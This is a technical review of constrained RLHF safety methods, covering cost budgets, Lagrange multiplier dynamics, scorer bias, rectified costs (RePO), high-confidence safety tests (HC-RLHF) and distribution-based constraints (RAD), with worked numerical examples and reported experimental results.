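Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while making each reward hit its threshold exactly. Its multipliers can become negative, which pushes a reward back down after it overshoots. Lowering the thresholds by 10% sped up early training but left the final evaluation score lower. Raising them by 10% also hurt, because training then continued past the point where the rewards were useful.

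Finding the thresholds took ten training runs. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that needs less training. It uses occasional evaluation scores to adjust the thresholds during a single run of twice the usual length. This version did well, but they caution that the range of workable thresholds was small in this test, so the first guesses may already have been good.

The equivalent for safety would be to have people rate harm at intervals during training and set the budget at the cost below which answers stop getting safer. This could be useful for a budget like −3, under which training keeps lowering the cost after the average answer is already on the safe side. But Moskovitz and colleagues did not study harm, and all their methods need some access to the true measure of quality, which for a chatbot means paying people to rate answers.

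A single threshold may also be too crude. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that this kind of limit keeps the policy near the starting model even where the reward model is still reliable. They sorted answers by whether they contained any token that was implausible under the reward model's training data. The reward model picked the better answer in 75.9% of comparisons when there was no such token and in 58.1% when there was. Its reliability therefore depends on an answer's content as well as its score, and a limit on the average score can't distinguish a good answer with a high score from a strange one that the reward model overrates.

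### Where the multiplier comes to rest

A budget constrains a scorer's output, but developers care about the model's real behaviour. Han worked out what happens when the two differ on average. Let $h$ be the true rate of an event such as harmful help, and let $\hat h$ be the average probability the scorer assigns to it. The bias is $m=\hat h-h$, which is positive if the scorer overstates the rate. As in Safe RLHF-V, the multiplier rises while $\hat h$ is above the budget $b$ and falls while it is below, but always stays between zero and its cap.

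Han's Proposition 1 describes where this rule can come to rest if random noise is ignored. A multiplier between zero and its cap stays put only if $\hat h=b$. Since $\hat h=h+m$, the true rate is then

$$h=b-m$$

A multiplier at zero stays there only if the rule doesn't raise it, which requires $\hat h\le b$, or equivalently $h\le b-m$. A multiplier at its cap stays there only if the rule doesn't lower it, which requires $\hat h\ge b$, or equivalently $h\ge b-m$. In every case, the threshold for $h$ is $b-m$, the budget minus the bias.

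The table applies this to a budget of 10%.

| Scorer's bias | Budget minus bias | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | The true rate settles at 10% |
| Overstates by 4 points | 6% | The true rate settles at 6% |
| Overstates by 16 points | −6% | No policy can comply, so the multiplier climbs to its cap |
| Understates by 5 points | 15% | The true rate settles at 15% |

If the model's rate is already below the level in the middle column, the multiplier drops to zero and the constraint stops affecting training. The proposition covers only the resting points and doesn't guarantee that training reaches one.

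Even an accurate scorer can have this problem. Suppose a scorer judges whether each answer is a refusal, and is right 90% of the time on both refusals and other answers. If $h$ is the true fraction of refusals, the fraction it labels as refusals is on average $0.9h+0.1(1-h)$, or $0.1+0.8h$. If half of all answers are refusals, the errors cancel and this fraction is 50%. If only 2% are refusals, it is 11.6%, because nearly all the answers are non-refusals and the scorer mislabels a tenth of those. To meet a budget of 10%, the model would have to stop refusing altogether. Rare events are therefore the hardest to budget for, and the bias can grow as training makes an event rarer.

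The multiplier in Safe RLHF also stops changing only when the cost model's average score equals the budget, so errors in that average shift the result in the same way. These errors are harder to detect because a learned cost has no true value to compare it with. Developers can check whether people agree with the sign of the cost, but not whether an average of −3 should have been −2.

### Refusals that weren't there

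Han's main scorer, the open four-billion-parameter model, had this kind of bias. It ranked answers well, scoring a harmful answer above a harmless one 84% to 90% of the time. But on harmless training prompts its average refusal probability was 0.18, while the labelled rate was 0.02. With a refusal budget of 10%, this bias of 0.16 puts the target at −6%, as in the table's third row.

As predicted, the refusal multiplier climbed in the runs with separately standardized advantages, reaching between 1.5 and 3.0, although the model actually refused only about 2% of harmless requests. The runs were too short for the multiplier to reach its cap of 10. With Han's learning rate of 0.5, an excess of 0.08 adds 0.04 to the multiplier per step, or 3.2 over 80 steps, so reaching the cap would take about 250 steps.

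The refusal penalty was correcting a problem that did not exist, and it interfered with the harm penalty. It pushed the model to refuse less, while the harm penalty pushed it to refuse dangerous requests. Together, the two budgets cut harmful answers only from 8.9% to 7.6%.

Han then tested the proposition more directly by distorting a scorer on purpose. These runs used Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities and had a smaller bias to begin with. Raising every probability to the power 0.3 inflates it (0.2 becomes 0.62), while cubing it shrinks it (0.2 becomes 0.008). Neither changes which of two answers scores higher. Han applied the distortions only to the penalty and the budget, not to the main reward.

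| Scores used for the budget | Final harm multiplier (one run) | Held-out harm (average of three runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 10 (the cap) | 7.1% |
| Unchanged | 1.42 | 7.5% |
| Deflated | 0 | 12.2% |

For each kind of score, all three runs ended in the predicted state. With deflated scores, the budget seemed to be met almost from the start, and harm was no lower than without a budget. With inflated scores, the model was about as safe as with unchanged scores, but the result depended on the cap. A cap of 5 or 20 would presumably have produced a different model under the same budget.

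### Correcting the scores

Because the problem is in the scores' average, not their ranking, Han rescales the scores before applying the budget. The judge model labelled answers from an unconstrained training run, and Han then fitted a non-decreasing step function that converts each score into the share of answers at that level that earned the label. With about 200 labels each for harm and refusal, the bias fell to about 0.01.

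The answers have to come from the whole run because a scorer's bias can change as the model changes. The refusal bias stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 throughout, but the scorer understated harm by 0.24 early on and by only 0.02 over the whole run.

The corrected scores are used only in the penalty and the budget. The main reward keeps the original scores because a step function gives many different answers the same value, which would erase the small differences that GRPO learns from. When Han also used corrected Jev scores in the main reward, harmful answers rose from 5.7% to 7.0%.

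With the main scorer, the correction kept the refusal multiplier at zero and cut harmful answers from 7.6% to 4.8%, with an improvement in every run. On HADES, a set of image-based attacks not used in training, harmful answers fell from 23.6% to 12.8%. Simpler fixes were less effective. In single runs with unscaled advantages, the rate of harmful answers was 9.0% with the refusal budget removed and 9.5% with it loosened to 26%, compared with 7.1% for the correction.

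The same judge supplied the labels for both the correction and the final evaluation, which could have made the result look better than it was. But when Han used labels from a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, harm with unscaled advantages was 6.6% instead of 6.1%, so most of the gain does not depend on the choice of judge.

The size of the gain is odd, though. In one corrected run, the judge labelled only 3.2% of the training answers harmful over the last 20 steps. The corrected estimates were within 3 percentage points of the labels, so the estimate was about 6% at most, well under the budget of 10%. Yet the harm multiplier averaged about 2 or more at the end of the corrected runs. According to Han's proposition, it cannot stay there and should fall until harm rises to 10% or the multiplier reaches zero. Han describes the multiplier as having settled, but 80 steps were probably too few for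 that, and longer training might undo some of the improvement.

Latham and Moharrami suggest a more cautious approach of tightening the threshold by the scorer's largest possible error. If a scorer's average error is at most 3 points, a budget of 7% keeps the true rate at or below 10%. The true rate may end up at 4%, which could make the model less helpful. If the possible error is larger than the budget, the method can't certify any policy, and their algorithm stops and reports this. Their error bound assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it does not automatically cover a neural scorer trained end to end.

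### Tightening the budget

If a budget works, a stricter one should produce a safer model. Han tested this with uncorrected Jev scores and unscaled advantages, using one run per setting.

| Harm budget | Scorer's harm estimate at the end | Final harm multiplier | Held-out harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0 | 12.2% |
| 20% | 15% | 0 | 12.0% |
| 10% | 12% | 1.42 | 7.6% |
| 5% | 9% | 3.78 | 6.5% |

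The order is right on each of the four sets of test prompts. With the 20% budget, the multiplier rose to 0.98, returned to zero by step 53 and stayed there, so the model ended up much like one trained without a budget. With the 5% budget, the multiplier was still rising when training ended.

The budget applies to the training prompts, so the held-out figures don't show whether the model met it. Han selected harmful prompts for training, which made harm more common in training than in the test. At the end of the run with a 10% budget, the harm rate in training was still 12% according to the scorer, although the held-out rate was 7.6%. Latham and Moharrami point out that a constraint on an average holds only for the prompts it averages over. A developer whose users ask different questions would have to measure the rate again.

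The measured harm rate also depends on the judge. For the same model, a stricter judge that could see the images put held-out harm at 15.0%. One person labelled 200 answers, and projecting those labels onto the full test gave 9.1%. All three methods ranked the budgets in the same order, so the evidence that a tighter budget makes the model safer is stronger than the evidence for any particular harm rate.

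Repeating the 10% budget with different random seeds gave widely different results.

| Run | Early harm estimate | Average harm multiplier | Harm without a budget | Harm with a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26% | 1.60 | 12.2% | 7.6% |
| Second | 36% | 2.36 | 10.8% | 5.1% |
| Third | 20% | 1.33 | 10.0% | 9.8% |

Runs with the same budget had harm rates from 5.1% to 9.8%. That range is much wider than the 1.1-point difference between the 10% and 5% budgets in the sweep, so one run at each budget isn't enough to tell their effects apart. The runs that started further over budget built up larger multipliers and improved more, so the result still depended on where training began. A budget should remove that dependence if the multiplier has time to settle.

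Correcting the Jev scores seems to have narrowed the range. Harm averaged 5.8% over three runs. It was 5.7% in the first and 5.2% in the second, so the third was about 6.5%.

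## Does an average cost within budget keep each answer safe?

An average cost within budget leaves room for harmful answers. The budget is a relaxed form of a stricter rule that Dai and colleagues first wrote down:

$$C(x,y)\le 0\quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every answer } y \text{ the model gives}$$

A language model can't satisfy that rule literally, because it gives at least a tiny probability to every string of tokens. Training can make harmful answers very rare, but it can't rule them out.

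### How safe answers offset unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this loophole safety compensation. In its example, a model answers two prompts, one at a cost of −10 and the other at a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a budget of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. The same thing happened within a single prompt in the door-lock example, where a third of the answers were still break-in instructions.

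A model can meet a stricter budget and still give a harmful answer. This model would exceed a budget of −3, which Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds. But if the safe answer's cost fell from −10 to −12, the average would be −3.5, which is within that budget, even though the harmful answer hadn't changed.

To see whether this happens in training, Peng and colleagues picked sets of prompts on which Alpaca-7B started above, near or below an average cost of zero. On the set where it started below zero, the model already satisfied the constraint even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF did little to change that share, and by the end of training about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still unsafe, averaged over five runs.

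Peng and colleagues chose those prompts to expose the problem, so a third is not a typical figure. For Beaver-v3, the figure was 2.45%. But they also scored Beaver-v1, the first-round model, on ordinary test prompts. Its average cost was −12.5, far below the budget of zero, but 9.4% of its answers had a positive cost.

### Counting only positive costs

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method that Peng and colleagues propose, replaces every negative cost with zero:

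$$C^+(x,y)=\max\big(C(x,y),\,0\big)$$

The two answers above now have costs of 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Making the safe answer even safer would not lower that average. The average of $C^+$ is zero only if every answer the model gives is safe, so requiring a zero average can replace the original rule.

In the door-lock example, the rectified costs are 3 for the break-in instructions and 0 for both the partial answer and the refusal. The shares in the table come from the same formula as before.

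| Penalty | Full harmful answer | Safe partial answer | Refusal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cost, λ ≈ 0.37 (budget of 0) | 33% | 53% | 15% | 1.03 |
| Ordinary cost, λ = 1 (budget of −1.88) | 2% | 49% | 49% | 0.05 |
| Positive cost only, λ = 1 | 11% | 79% | 11% | 0.89 |
| Positive cost only, λ = 3 | 0.03% | 88% | 12% | 0.76 |

In this example, removing the harmful answer lowers the average reward from 1.03 to 0.76. Using an ordinary budget to remove most of that answer's probability lowers the reward far more, because the ordinary penalty keeps favouring the refusal for being safer than necessary. The rectified penalty is the same for all safe answers, so only their rewards and the starting model's probabilities determine how often each appears.

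The harmful share never quite reaches zero, however large λ becomes. Peng and colleagues therefore don't treat λ as a true Lagrange multiplier. The usual theory needs some policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, and an average of numbers that are never negative cannot go below zero. Their update can only increase λ:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\min\big(\lambda+\alpha\,\overline{C^+},\ \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

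The ceiling on λ was 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Once λ reaches its ceiling, training uses a fixed weight on positive costs.

Kim, Kim and colleagues also return to the original rule in SafeDPO. They show that under mild assumptions the best policy has a closed form, meaning a formula gives it directly. They then train towards that policy without a multi-stage pipeline.

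### What RePO does to each answer

PPO updates the model using advantages, and a negative cost advantage means only that an answer was safer than expected, so the answer may still be unsafe. RePO therefore uses the cost model's score for the finished answer to choose the training objective. If the score is zero or below, RePO uses only the clipped reward objective. If the score is positive, it uses Safe RLHF's combination of reward and cost, divided by $1+\lambda$.

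At the start of training on the door-lock question, with λ = 1, Safe RLHF pushes the partial answer and the refusal up equally, each with a combined advantage of +0.5. RePO pushes the partial answer up by 0.33 and the refusal down by 1.67, because it scores both on helpfulness alone. Both methods push the harmful answer down by 1.

So at this point RePO discourages the refusal more strongly than the break-in instructions. Peng and colleagues also multiply the reward term by 0.1 for Alpaca, which reduces the push against the refusal to 0.17 and increases the push against the harmful answer to 1.6. The split is an approximation, because it omits the credit that the exact gradient of the rectified objective would give safe answers for avoiding the penalty.

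### RePO's results

Peng and colleagues used Dai and colleagues' first-round reward and cost models both for training and for part of the evaluation. They also had GPT-4o judge the safety of answers to 518 prompts.

| | Change in reward | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | – | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
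| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | – | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO made both models safer than Safe RLHF did, by either measure, with no loss of reward. The two safety columns differ largely because of the prompts. On 100 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF data, GPT-4o judged 94% of the RePO-trained Alpaca's answers safe, close to the cost model's figure. On 100 prompts about physical safety, such as one asking why you should hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque, it judged 49% safe, compared with 22% for Safe RLHF.

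The higher reward is suspicious. Every policy that satisfies the strict rule also satisfies the average one, so a stricter constraint can't improve the best attainable balance of reward and KL penalty. Either something else raised the reward, or Safe RLHF stopped short of its own optimum. The average cost of −12.5, against a budget of zero, suggests the second explanation.

RePO and Safe RLHF were trained with different settings, though Peng and colleagues treat the comparison between them as a test of the rectified cost alone. For Llama, RePO used a learning rate 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's. It also multiplied the reward term by 0.05, a factor that does not appear in the listed settings for Safe RLHF. For Alpaca, the baseline was the released Beaver-v1, which Dai and colleagues had trained with their own settings. The case for RePO would be stronger if both methods had used the same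 learning rate and relative weight on reward.

It is also hard to tell from these tests how much helpfulness RePO gives up. The reward scores come from the same model that supplied the training signal, and GPT-4o was told to prioritize harmlessness in the head-to-head comparisons. Even so, when GPT-4o compared the Llama models on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, RePO and Safe RLHF each won 42% of the comparisons, although GPT-4o judged RePO's answers safe more often (86% against 73%). RePO's answers may therefore have been worse in other ways. None of the test sets consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which would reveal excess caution.

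RePO ignores how far below zero the cost model scores a safe answer, so drift in those scores can't use up or free up the budget. But the sign of the score matters more than in Safe RLHF. If the cost model gives a harmful answer −0.5, RePO trains on that answer for helpfulness alone, whereas Safe RLHF would still train somewhat toward lower cost. Dai and colleagues' cost models got the sign wrong for about one answer in seven in the later rounds.

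Errors in the other direction accumulate. Suppose every answer is safe, but errors keep the average of $C^+$ at 0.5. With Alpaca's learning rate of 0.1, λ would rise by 0.05 per step, reach its ceiling of 15 from 1 in 280 steps, and could not come back down.

### Testing the model before releasing it

A different weakness of Safe RLHF is that nobody checks whether the finished model meets its budget on new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds such a check in a method called HC-RLHF. The method sets some prompts aside, trains a candidate model on the rest, and then scores the candidate's answers to the reserved prompts. If those $m$ answers have an average cost $\bar C$ and a standard deviation $s$, the test calculates an upper bound on the true average:

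$$U=\bar C+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error, 10% in the experiments, and $t_{1-\delta}$ comes from a standard table of Student's t-distribution, which is used for small samples. With 4,000 answers it is about 1.28. If $U$ is at or below a threshold of zero, HC-RLHF returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developers might go back to the model they started with. The chance that HC-RLHF returns a model whose true average is over the threshold is at most 10%.

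To make candidates likely to pass, the method also tightens the constraint during training:

$$\bar C+K s\le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. The margin $K$ grows as the training batch shrinks, and the researchers enlarge it further because training in effect tries out many models on the same data. Their settings give a $K$ of about 0.97 if the batch means the 32 answers on each processor, or about 0.50 if it means all 128 answers on four processors. Either way, the average has to be at least half a standard deviation below the threshold. The final test needs a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations.

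This makes safety compensation harder, because answers that vary widely in cost have a large standard deviation. A model whose costs are −10 half the time and +5 half the time has an average cost of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 7.5, so it would fail the training constraint with either value of $K$. But with $K=0.5$, it would pass if its safe answers had a cost of −15 instead of −10.

The final test hardly restricts compensation. With 4,000 reserved answers, the upper bound for the original mixture is −2.5 + 0.15, or −2.35. A model that gives a harmful answer half the time could therefore pass with high confidence, because the guarantee applies to the average cost.

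### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the average cost as scored by the cost model, so it can't detect errors that the model makes consistently. HC-RLHF also trained its cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that set zero as the boundary between safe and harmful answers. An average cost below zero therefore has no definite meaning in terms of harm. Adding those labels would fix this problem without changing the statistics.

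The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as the test set. The researchers acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection, and that harmful requests may become more common after release. Using the t-distribution also assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for 4,000 answers. The researchers also offer a version that needs only a known range for the costs. If costs span 40 points, its margin with 4,000 answers is about 0.68 points, which is still small compared with the differences between models.

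In 30 repeated trials with Qwen2-1.5B at a threshold of zero, every candidate passed, so the method never returned "No Solution Found". None of the candidates exceeded the threshold on a large held-out set. This is consistent with the guarantee but only weak evidence for it, because 30 successes could also occur with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

A second experiment with Llama-3.2-3B used thresholds from 0 down to −12, with one run for each. Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five.

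HC-RLHF seems no less helpful than Safe RLHF. In a comparison on 100 prompts with Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4o-mini rated HC-RLHF's answers more helpful in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%. As with RePO, though, a tighter constraint can't make better results attainable. HC-RLHF also used a different optimizer, a simpler method without critics that compares two answers to each prompt. The margin $K$ also acts as a much stricter budget, so Safe RLHF with the same optimizer and a lower budget might have done as well.

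### Comparing whole distributions

The University of Massachusetts group behind HC-RLHF later turned to the spread of costs itself. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, start from an idea called first-order stochastic dominance. Sort a model's answers from lowest to highest cost, and let $Q(q)$ be the cost below which a fraction $q$ of them fall, so that $Q(0.9)$ is the 90th percentile. A trained model's costs are better in this sense if

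$$Q_\pi(q)\le Q_{\text{ref}}(q)\quad\text{for every } q \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where "ref" is the starting model. In other words, for any level of cost, the trained model exceeds that level no more often than the starting model did.

Suppose half of the starting model's answers have a cost of −1 and the other half a cost of +2, and training changes these costs to −10 and +5. The average cost falls from 0.5 to −2.5, but the worse half of the answers has become more harmful, so the change fails the dominance requirement.

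Dominance alone is an odd safety rule, however, because it only compares the trained model with the starting model. If the starting model's costs had been +5 and +8, a change to −10 and +5 would satisfy the rule with half the answers still unsafe. The rule also prevents the share of very safe answers from falling. In the door-lock example, a third of the starting answers are refusals, which have the lowest cost, so the trained model would have to refuse at least a third of the time. Up to a third of its answers could still be break-in instructions, and the best policy under those limits is the starting model.

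### What the training constraint requires

The method that Chittepu and colleagues actually train with, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), asks for a minimum amount of improvement:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)_+\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa$$

The subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero, and the weighting $w$ lets developers emphasize the worst answers. RAD estimates the percentiles from sampled answers and smooths the integral to get a gradient.

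The formula adds up improvements and ignores deteriorations. Suppose half the answers improve from −1 to −10 and the other half worsen from +2 to +5. The score is 4.5, half of the 9-point improvement, with nothing subtracted for the 3-point deterioration. A policy can therefore satisfy the constraint without dominating the starting model.

With equal weights, RAD's constraint is looser than an average budget set κ below the starting model's cost. The fall in average cost equals the total improvement minus the total deterioration, so if the average falls by κ, the improvement must be at least κ. Every policy that meets the budget therefore also meets RAD's constraint.

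The weighting is what can make RAD stricter about the worst answers. It connects the method to spectral risk measures, a family of summaries used in finance:

$$\rho_w=\int_0^1 w(q)\,Q(q)\,dq$$

Equal weights give the ordinary average. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth of answers gives their average cost, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). The weights can also rise smoothly with cost, as with $3q^2$, which gives the worst answers three times the average weight and the safest almost none. With weight only on the worst tenth, the change from −1 and +2 to −10 and +5 scores zero and fails.

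Chittepu and colleagues prove that the fall in any of these measures equals the weighted improvement minus the weighted deterioration. Meeting the constraint therefore guarantees a fall of κ only if there is no deterioration. They say that deterioration typically approaches zero near the end of training, but the constraint does not require it to.

### Better tails, higher averages

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, with three runs for each weighting. RAD's κ was 10 and Safe RLHF's budget was −10, which are comparable settings because the starting model's average cost was close to zero. The table shows the share of answers that the cost model classified as safe. It also shows results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, where GPT-4o-mini judged which method's answer was less harmful.

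| Weighting | Safe answers | RAD less harmful than Safe RLHF | RAD more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| 90th percentile only | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Power ($3q^2$) | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Wang (from insurance pricing) | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

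Safe RLHF's safety rate was 93%. Equal weights did no better, as the algebra would suggest. Weightings that emphasize bad answers generally did better, though the advantage on HarmBench was modest and several differences were within the variation between runs. The power and exponential weightings had the clearest advantages.

The CVaR version gives the best evidence that average cost can be a misleading measure of safety. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but a larger share of its answers were safe, and the worst tenth of its answers had lower costs than Safe RLHF's worst tenth.

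The improvement sometimes came with less helpful answers. When the reward model compared answers for helpfulness, the CVaR, linear and 90th-percentile versions lost to Safe RLHF more often than they won, and the other four were about equal to it. RAD also used the critic-free optimizer, so the effect of the constraint is again mixed with the effect of the training method.

RAD's constraint doesn't need a meaningful zero because it measures improvement from the starting model, but the "safe" percentages in the table still do. The cost model can also still score particular answers wrongly, and emphasizing the tail can magnify those errors. If a harmless answer gets a very high cost because it contains an alarming word, it falls among the worst tenth, where it has the most influence.

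The average budget also has practical advantages that these methods lack. In later work on steering a frozen model as it writes, Chittepu and colleagues went back to limiting average cost, which let them find the multiplier with a small set of prompts. They describe the result as a soft constraint on average cost, as in Safe RLHF.

### Putting people into the final test

All three repairs rely on the cost model both to train the language model and to define success. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) points to a way to reduce that reliance. It takes human ratings as the true measure of harm and uses them to calibrate machine scores, so that a tail measure such as CVaR stays below a chosen level.

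HC-RLHF's final test could use human judgements more directly. Suppose people label 4,000 reserved answers as harmful or not and find 2% harmful. The version of the test that requires only a known range adds a margin of about 1.7 percentage points. Developers could then say with 90% confidence that the true rate, as those people would judge it, is below 3.7% on the same kind of prompts. A cost model could still guide the training, but its errors would no longer affect the guarantee. Safe answers also could not offset harmful ones, because a "not harmful" label counts as zero rather than as a negative number.

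## How does the multiplier behave during training and on larger models?

A cost budget affects the model only through the multiplier λ, so its effect depends on how fast λ moves and where it ends up. Dai and colleagues published one curve of λ, from the first round of Safe RLHF, alongside the moving average of the cost. They take it as evidence that λ shrinks once the model meets the budget, which keeps training from pushing safety further than necessary. They also write that any change in the model's potential harm is "rapidly reflected in the multiplier". Under their update rule, this is true when λ is large but not when it is small.

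### Fast at the top, slow at the bottom

Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of λ by $\alpha\lambda v$, where $v$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the budget. For λ itself, this means

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k\,e^{\alpha\lambda_k v}\approx\lambda_k+\alpha\lambda_k^2\,v$$

The size of the step therefore depends on the square of λ. With the later rounds' learning rate of 0.04 and a cost 2 points over budget, one update takes λ from 1 to 1.083, but from 0.05 only to 0.0502. If the violation stays the same, the steps add up to a simple rule:

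$$\frac{1}{\lambda_k}\approx\frac{1}{\lambda_0}-\alpha k v$$

Han and Safe RLHF-V use the more common additive update, which changes λ by $\alpha v$ regardless of λ's current value. The table compares the two updates at the same learning rate, with a cost 2 points away from the budget.

| Change in λ | Updates needed, logarithmic | Updates needed, additive |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.05 up to 1 | about 240 | 12 |
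| From 1 up to 5 | 11 | 50 |
| From 1 down to 0.05 | about 240 | 12 |

A round of Safe RLHF probably updates λ fewer than 240 times. The first round went through 5,318 prompts three times, which makes about 125 updates if the trainer updated λ once per batch of 128 prompts (16 on each of eight processors).

This may help explain why Peng and colleagues measured an average cost of −12.5 for the first-round model, far below its budget of zero. If the average cost was 5 points under budget for the whole round, λ would have fallen from 1 to only about 0.14 at the first round's learning rate of 0.01. Training would then have penalized cost until the end, even though the model already met the budget.

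A low λ also recovers slowly. If the model then learned a new way to earn reward through harmful answers and its cost rose to 2 points over budget, λ would need more than 300 updates to get back to 1. Dai and colleagues partly avoided this problem by restarting λ at 0.5 in the second round and at 1 in the third.

### Starting value, cap and averaging window

The starting value matters more with a logarithmic update than with an additive one. A run that started at 0.05 might end before λ became large enough to have much effect. Ji and colleagues found that Safe RLHF-V gave similar results with every starting value they tried. However, they used the additive update, so their finding may not apply to the original method.

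Safe RLHF divides its loss by $1+\lambda$, so the cost term gets $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the total weight and the reward term gets the rest. The cost term's share is 5% at λ = 0.05, 50% at λ = 1 and 83% at λ = 5. Doubling λ from 5 to 10 raises that share only to 91%, but cuts the reward term's share from 17% to 9%. So even with the division, a large λ leaves little weight on helpfulness.

Without a cap, the logarithmic update can make λ grow out of control. If the cost stayed 2 points over budget at a learning rate of 0.04, λ would pass 5 on the 11th update, 60 on the 14th and 8,000 on the 15th. When λ is 60, the reward has less than 2% of the weight. In Han's runs with inflated scores, λ rose to its cap of 10 and stayed there.

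The training script on Hugging Face that caps λ at 5 carries a PKU-Alignment copyright notice, so the cap probably comes from the group's own released code rather than from the user who uploaded the script. The script can delay the first update of λ, but the delay is set to zero, so λ starts changing immediately. With the script's learning rate of 0.1, a 2-point violation would take λ from 1 to the cap in five updates.

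The script averages costs over a window of 128 answers, which greatly reduces the noise. If the costs of individual answers have a standard deviation of 8, an average of 16 answers is typically off by 2 points, and an average of 128 by only 0.7. But the longer window also makes the average lag behind the changing model. Each processor generates 16 answers at a time, so if it keeps its own window, the window covers eight batches and the average answer in it is three or four batches old.

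### Why cost and multiplier can swing

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* illustrates the problem with a small example. A model has two possible answers, a harmful one with a reward of 1 and a safe one with a reward of 0. It may give the harmful answer at most 30% of the time, which is also how often the starting model gives it. The best policy is therefore the starting model itself, and the correct multiplier is 1, because at that value the penalty cancels the harmful answer's extra reward.

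Suppose λ starts below 1. The harmful answer then has the higher net score, so its share climbs above 30% and λ begins to rise. When λ reaches 1, the share stops climbing but is still well above 30%, so λ keeps rising and the penalty becomes strong enough to make the share fall. λ is still above 1 when the share drops below 30%, so the share keeps falling as λ comes down. The share recovers only after λ drops below 1, and the cycle repeats.

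In the paper's simulation, with a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and λ, the ordinary method never settled. In a linear approximation near the solution, the update order determines whether the swings grow or shrink. If the policy and λ update simultaneously, each using the other's old value, the swings grow by about 2% per step. If λ updates second and uses the new policy, they shrink by about 1.5% per step. Safe RLHF updates λ second, but its moving average includes answers from older policies, which brings back some of the delay caused by using old values.

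Slowing λ down also helps. In the same approximation, simultaneous updates settle if the step size for λ is below about 0.24, or if the KL weight is above about 0.13 (the paper used 0.05). Classic convergence proofs support this, since they let the policy adapt quickly and λ slowly. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a λ that reacts too slowly lets the policy violate its constraints. With Safe RLHF's logarithmic update, the same learning rate can move λ too fast when it is large and too slowly when it is small, because the same violation moves λ a hundred times as far at λ = 5 as at λ = 0.5.

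In Han's run on a vision-language model with a 10% harm budget, the harm multiplier λ rose to 2.0 and then fell to 1.4 by the end of training. This looks like a mild overshoot, though 80 steps are too few to tell whether more swings would follow. With a 5% budget, λ settled only in a longer run of 120 steps.

### Reacting to the present as well as the past

The additive update makes λ proportional to the running sum of all past violations. Engineers call this integral control, and it is prone to overshooting because the sum keeps growing until the violation has completely disappeared. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed the standard remedy from control engineering, a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

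$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ K_P\,v_k+K_I\sum_{i\le k}v_i+K_D\,\max(0,\ \bar C_k-\bar C_{k-1})\right)$$

The proportional term responds to the current violation, and the derivative term responds to rising cost. If the average cost climbs from 3 points under budget to 1 point under, the derivative term can raise λ before the model exceeds the budget.

The next table shows the effect of the proportional term as a violation shrinks from 4 points to zero, with gains of $K_I=0.1$ and $K_P=0.2$.

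| Violation | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ, integral only | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| λ, integral and proportional | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

With the integral alone, λ peaks just as the violation disappears, so the policy is likely to overshoot. Adding the proportional term makes λ high from the start, and it is already falling by the time the model reaches its budget.

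Stooke and colleagues reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. They also made the controller easier to tune by correcting for the different scales of reward and cost. Scale matters for Safe RLHF too, because the 83% share at λ = 5 describes only the weights in the formula. If the cost term's gradient is twice as long as the reward term's, cost accounts for two thirds of their combined length even at λ = 1, where the weights are equal.

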